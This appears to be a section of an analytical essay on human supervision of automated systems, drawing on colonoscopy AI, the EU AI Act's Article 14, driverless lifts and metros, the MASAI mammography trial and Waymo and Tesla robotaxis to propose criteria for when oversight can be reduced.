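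Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The busier doctors may have hurried, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The patients also changed, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that adjusting for the known differences between the two groups probably didn't remove all of them.

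A further reason for doubt is that the detection rate was also lower with the software on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before the software arrived, though this difference could be chance. Dependence on the software would more easily explain a fall when it was off than a fall when it was on. A change in patients or workload could explain both.

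Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Researchers found no sign of deskilling at one centre where half the examination rooms had similar software from 2021 to 2023, but they too asked for larger and longer studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The software's benefit is also less certain than early trials suggested. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned it, and a three-month trial at Stanford found no significant improvement in detection. The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't yet prove that AI makes them worse.

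### False assurance and misplaced blame

If people are unreliable supervisors, requiring them to supervise may do harm. In a 2022 paper, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An official can defend a doubtful program by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

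When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Tempe fits both arguments fairly well. Uber relied on the driver to handle emergencies that its software wasn't allowed to brake for, but hardly checked whether its drivers were watching. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. However, she had real control and chose to use her phone, so she is a less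 sympathetic example than a supervisor who was trying to pay attention. The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus may be closer to what Elish has in mind.

Neither argument shows that people should stop supervising machines. Green proposes requiring a government agency to show evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before relying on their oversight. This test is sensible for companies too, and researchers have tried several ways to help people pass it.

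### Measures that help

A manager can plant known errors among the real cases. Airport scanners do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Planting errors makes them less rare and lets the manager measure how many a checker misses. If a checker misses 30 out of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate is probably between about 21 and 39 per cent. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's group gave searchers short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. The searchers then missed fewer of the rare targets.

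Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling checkers immediately which errors were planted should reduce this problem. Planting errors works much better for checking parcels and scans than for supervising moving cars. Putting a pedestrian in front of a test driver would be unsafe, so a simulator is the obvious substitute.

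Checkers can also commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first on 199 people. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they simply got a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first is therefore most useful where the checker is at least as good as the machine.

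The oldest experiments support limiting the workload. Mackworth's watchers kept up their early performance when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, and people in the flight simulation caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task. Some regulators already set such limits. US rules, for example, allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 slides a day for cervical cancer. Uber increased the workload by giving one person the work of two people.

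Practice is harder to assess. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next without the automation. Practice should therefore cover diagnosis and decisions as well as the controls. Even so, practice may not be enough, since the Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

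None of these measures helps a person who has only a second to act. In those cases the machine still needs a reliable automatic response, as Bainbridge advised.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing and decisions about public benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

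Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

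This is better than only requiring a person to approve each decision, because it covers the system's design and the supervisor's authority. But it sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, and awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that experts are prone to the bias too and that instructions don't prevent it. Unless regulators ask for evidence that the supervision works, a provider could satisfy much of the wording with a stop button and a training course.

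The Act also leaves out some of the systems in which supervision has failed. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which the EU regulates through its vehicle-approval laws. And it wouldn't clearly cover a program like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Its duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

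## When can human supervision be reduced?

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, but it doesn't specify a minimum for a harmless or well-tested system. The minimum matters because supervision is expensive. A robotaxi with a test driver needs one employee per car, while Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. In medicine, the main concern is often skilled staff's time. A radiologist who spends an hour on scans that almost certainly show nothing can't spend it on patients who are ill.

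Supervisors can also add errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the better of the two. Suppose a machine gets a share $p$ of cases wrong, and a person corrects a share $d$ of those errors but also wrongly overrules a share $h$ of the right answers. The person reduces the total number of errors only if

$$p\,d > (1-p)\,h.$$

If the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the person catches 70 per cent of its errors, the person can wrongly overrule up to 3.7 per cent of the right answers and still help. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, that limit falls to 0.07 per cent. A person who meets so few errors is also more likely to miss them. (The formula counts all errors equally, although some are far worse than others.)

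So removing a person can make a system safer as well as cheaper, and some machines have run without an operator for decades.

### Lifts

Early lift operators worked the doors by hand and had to stop the car level with the floor. A passenger who tripped in the doorway could be badly hurt before the operator stopped the car (Henn, 2015, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*). Manufacturers added automatic stopping and doors with safety bumpers, and in 1900 they introduced a lift that needed no operator. People hated it, and walked out when they saw nobody at the controls.

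In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, so building owners demanded a change. The industry ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers using automatic lifts, and gave passengers a recorded voice, a red stop button and an emergency phone. Even so, Henn reports that automatic lifts took more than 50 years to become ubiquitous.

This history explains why people accepted automatic lifts, but it isn't evidence that the lifts were safer. The better reason to trust them is their simple environment. The car moves only up and down, the shaft keeps out almost everything that could get in its way, including hazards such as road workers, and stopping is nearly always safe, if unpleasant for passengers. Some supervision also remains, because a passenger can stop the car and phone for remote assistance with the very few kinds of problem a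 lift can have.

### Driverless metros

Metros are a harder case because trains are fast and crowded. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the public transport industry's international association, reports 2,279 km of fully automated lines in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11 per cent of the world's metro network. The first of these lines opened in 1981, and their total length grew by 75 per cent between 2020 and 2023.

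UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) describes the grades of train automation. At grade 1 a driver does everything, with automatic protection in the background. At grade 2 the train starts and stops automatically, but the driver still closes the doors and deals with disruptions. At grade 3 an attendant on board takes over those two jobs. At grade 4 the train runs with no staff on board. Closing the doors and dealing with disruptions are automated last because they involve people and unexpected events, which are harder for automation to handle than moving along a track.

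Operators reached grade 4 largely by changing the trains' surroundings. Metro trains run on a right-of-way that nobody else uses, and in 2018, 77 per cent of stations on automated lines had platform screen doors, which keep passengers off the track. Other stations rely on sensors. According to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, Nuremberg's driverless lines, for example, have cameras and radar at the platforms and sensors that detect intruders in the tunnel.

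Without such changes, the driver may still be useful. In a Railway Technology report, a train drivers' union describes a London Underground driver who saw a child's hand reaching up from the track when the automatic devices showed that the platform was clear. The operator replied that a driverless network would have a different design. The incident is a good argument for keeping drivers on that line as it stood, but it is only weak evidence against driverless lines with platform doors.

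Driverless metros do have accidents. On 24 May 2021 an empty train on an automated line in Kuala Lumpur stopped because its onboard controller had failed. The control centre sent an employee to drive it manually, and he went the wrong way (New Straits Times, 2021). The train hit an automated one carrying 213 passengers. More than 200 people were injured in the 23-year-old system's first major crash, according to Associated Press' *Malaysian Official Says Train Crash Caused by Human Error* (2021). The transport minister first blamed the driver, but two weeks later MalaysiaNow (2021) reported that the inquiry's findings included technical faults and poor communication between the driver and the control centre.

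A railway that removes its drivers still needs a few people who can drive, and they will get little practice. Bainbridge described this problem, in which an operator must take over just when something has gone wrong. Platform doors can also endanger passengers. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) records the death of a woman trapped by a platform door on a driverless line. Despite its title, the entry leaves open whether the cause was a malfunction or an operating error.

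### The MASAI trial

Lifts and metros began running without operators after engineers simplified their surroundings. Doctors can't simplify a patient's body in this way, so reducing supervision in medicine depends on identifying which cases need less of it. The best test so far is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the programme, but in the trial the number of radiologists depended on a score from Transpara, a commercial AI program.

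Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. The radiologists knew the score, because the researchers wanted them to be more alert where cancer was more common. The radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on Transpara's marks around suspicious areas. If Transpara failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

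| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row of the table, interval cancers, matters most for safety. These cancers appear after a clear result and before the next screening, so a rise would have suggested that single readers were missing dangerous tumours.

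ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reprints the journal's press release, says that AI support reduces these later diagnoses by 12 per cent. The trial doesn't establish this. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, give a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial set out to show that the rate would not rise by more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly succeeded. That is enough to justify a cheaper method, but it isn't proof of a better one.

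AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been detected within two years otherwise. Finding them early may still save lives, or it may mean treating some tumours that would never have done harm. An increase in the lowest-grade growths still confined to the milk ducts would have added to such overtreatment, but Hernström and colleagues found no such increase. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most, with 100 cases in the AI-supported group and 67 in the other. Later screening rounds will be more informative.

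MASAI doesn't support removing the last radiologist. The program labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 39 per cent. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the existing 1,110. In another trial, no person read the scans that the software rated low-risk. Radiologists' workload fell by 64 per cent and detection rose, but recalls rose by about 15 per cent, which exceeded the trial's limit.

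Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the MASAI method, and quotes the trial's leader as saying that getting started mostly means connecting the software to existing systems. Other hospitals may find it harder. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that British screening services met a distribution shift when they ran Google's mammography program on live cases, and had to reset its thresholds. Updates can also change a program's scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program on the same mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. This was an improvement, but a hospital that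 uses the new version with the old cut-off isn't using quite the system that was tested.

### Leaving the driver's seat

Robotaxi companies have had to build up a driving record with people on board and then decide when it was good enough to reduce supervision, because they can't close the streets or send difficult cases to a second reader.

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, began in 2009 with trained drivers behind the wheel. In 2017 Waymo started running some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, at first with an employee in the back. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. In newer cities it has usually followed the same sequence, starting with trained drivers, then offering driverless rides to employees and later to the public.

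Waymo published some of the evidence behind the 2020 step. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, all but 65,000 with a trained driver. Whenever a driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. It counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 that the drivers had apparently prevented, and judged that none of the 47 would have caused severe injury. On these figures, the drivers prevented one contact every 210,000 miles. This directly measures what a supervisor adds, although it depends on the simulator correctly predicting how other people would have reacted.

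Waymo still had little data on serious harm. Under the benchmark it now uses, average human drivers would have only about 1.3 crashes with serious injuries in 6.1 million miles. Waymo therefore removed its drivers based on minor events, simulation and engineering judgement, and the good injury record came later.

Tesla, by contrast, had long sold driver-assistance software that car owners supervised. When it launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not steer it. That September, Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that used freeways. In January 2026, it began offering some rides in Austin with no employee on board, alongside supervised ones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had no permit for driverless service, it launched with employees in the driver's seat.

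Supervising from the passenger seat is a compromise that is hard to defend on safety grounds. A supervisor there can deal with a car that is waiting in the wrong place, but has fewer options than a driver when something happens quickly, and stopping may be the wrong one. Tesla also published much less than Waymo. Waymo's crash list lets outsiders repeat its comparison with human drivers, while Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in the service's first months. Tesla's reduction in supervision may have been reasonable, but outsiders had little basis for checking whether it was.

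Both companies still have people help the cars remotely, and can also put trained people back in the driver's seat. Waymo did so for its freeway tests after California barred it from freeways in November 2026.

### Do more general models end brittleness?

Developers hope that better models will allow the next reductions in supervision. They argue that brittleness was a feature of small models trained on one narrow dataset, and that a model with broad knowledge can work out what to do in a scene it has never encountered.

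Some evidence supports them. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, the robot-control model from the LIBERO experiments, on chores in homes absent from its training data. Most of its training examples came from other kinds of robot, other tasks and the web. As the company increased the number of training homes to about 100, the robot's performance in new homes approached that of a version trained in the test homes. This suggests that training in a variety of homes can substitute for training in the home where the robot will work. In another test, however, adding a few objects to the scene made the same model fail most of the time.

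In December 2025, Waymo described how its driving system combines fast perception software with a slower model based on Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the fast software may find enough room to pass, while the slower model can indicate that driving past a fire is a bad idea. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, writes out its reasoning about a scene before choosing a path. Nvidia reported up to 12 per cent better planning on difficult cases than with a version that only predicted paths. That gain is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the model had ended brittleness.

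Developers also use general models to simulate rare events. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator that can generate camera and laser data for scenes its cars have hardly ever recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. This weakens the old objection that a simulator contains only what its designers built by hand, though someone still has to decide which scenes to generate. Two months later a Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater it had detected, so being able to simulate a flood evidently doesn't ensure that the car will respond correctly to one.

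The sceptics think the problem lies deeper. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that computers can win at chess by brute force because no unexpected piece can appear on the board, whereas roads are full of surprises. People handle those surprises with knowledge from outside driving, and a system without such general abilities needs separate training for each one. He concludes that engineers should "box in" their systems by controlling where they operate. Developers can accept this argument about systems that lack general abilities, because they claim to be adding those abilities to theirs. The dispute is over whether they have added enough, and whether the abilities work reliably in the second or two a car may have to react.

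End-to-end learning, a newer method in which one network goes from camera images to driving decisions, produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but Koopman suspects that it may be hard to find the data that will correct unwanted behaviour. He cites the Austin school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, though he admits that this explanation of the failure is speculation. Waymo blamed the original fault on a change in how its software predicted what other road users would do, which could happen in a system of any design.

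The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* in August 2023, just after California let Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco. Within a week, one driverless car had got stuck in wet concrete and about ten had stalled after losing contact with their base. Marcus predicted that such failures would continue for years, in cars and then in home robots, and called it "insane" to expand without a serious solution to edge cases.

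Marcus was right that the failures would continue. He was also right that driverless cars would still need people on call, as all seven companies confirmed to Senator Markey in 2026. His warning about expansion fits Cruise, whose car dragged a woman less than two months after he gave it, but not Waymo, which expanded without solving edge cases and still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Brooks's claim that language models "cannot reason at all" has held up less well. Tang and colleagues trained a model to reason before moving a robot arm, and it did far better than π0.5 on new tasks, though no better when the camera images changed.

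The optimists have been wrong about timing. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, and in July 2025 he expected the service to reach half the US population by the end of that year. Neither happened. But the optimists also made a more basic claim, that a car could carry the public through a large city with nobody at the wheel and injure fewer people than human drivers do. That claim has held up in the places where Waymo operates.

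Koopman goes too far in saying that the industry, by relying on remote assistants, has "already admitted defeat" on handling edge cases alone. Lifts have emergency phones and driverless metros have control rooms, and few people would call either a failure. General models have made robots less brittle, so robots should need help less often, but the remaining failures are still too unpredictable for operators to do without remote assistance.

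### Criteria for reducing supervision

The more severe the possible errors, the more evidence a company should need before it reduces supervision. A misplaced parcel costs \$20, so a manager can stop checking and start again if it goes badly. A company can't use this trial-and-error approach when mistakes could kill people. A machine that can stop safely also needs less supervision, because it can wait for help instead of needing someone to be watching already.

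Both depend on the machine detecting its own limits. If it doesn't, it neither stops nor alerts the person on call. A stable environment makes this detection easier because fewer new situations arise. Where engineers can't stabilise the environment, they can reduce supervision only in the conditions they have tested, restoring it in all others.

The evidence should cover the version in use, because miles from older versions help only if the update made nothing worse. This is demanding even for Waymo, whose fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that rate, a release that lasts a month covers roughly 16 million miles. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.19 per million miles, only just below the rate of 0.21 for average drivers.

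Finally, somebody should measure what the human check adds, either by simulating what would have happened without it, as Waymo did, or by randomly assigning cases, as in MASAI. If a check adds nothing, a company should improve or replace it before deciding that no check is needed. Michigan's fraud investigators, for example, needed better evidence than the program had.

The table applies these criteria to a parcel-picking arm in a fenced area, a robotaxi, and a program that decides whether someone must repay a benefit.

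| | Warehouse arm | Robotaxi | Benefits decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely error | Damaged or lost parcel; usually cheap | Death; irreversible | False debt or lost income; refundable, but the hardship isn't |
| Safe stop | Yes | Often, but not in a live lane or on a railway crossing | Yes: keep paying and take no action |
| Detects its limits | Drops often, wrong items less often | Sometimes | Poorly, if it only applies rules to incomplete records |
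| Environment | Controlled, but products change | Open | Laws and people's circumstances change |
| Evidence for current version | Thousands of picks a day | Strong for common crashes, weak for rare ones | Available only if someone audits decisions |
| Value of a human check | Easy to measure | Measurable with test drivers and simulation | High if the checker can get new evidence |

The warehouse arm is the best candidate for reduced supervision. As long as the fence keeps people out, its manager can replace continuous watching with remote help, a reject bin and daily checks of a random sample of parcels, and check more parcels for a while after each software update or change of stock. If staff work within the arm's reach, an error could injure someone, so the arm needs an independent force or distance monitor before anyone stops watching it.

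Waymo's record justifies running robotaxis with an empty driver's seat on the surface streets where it built that record, but not in freeway work zones, where the cars failed again after a repair. A sensible company would also give a major update to a small part of its fleet first, so that a new fault would affect dozens of cars instead of thousands. Remote assistants should stay, with enough spare staff to handle a power cut.

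The benefits program still needs some human supervision, even though it moves no machinery and can always wait, because a person who receives a false debt may not know how to challenge it and the agency may never learn that it was wrong. An agency could let a program approve straightforward payments and audit a sample of them, since a mistaken approval mostly costs the agency money. But before the agency demands repayment or stops a payment, an officer should look at payslips or call the employer, as Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt.
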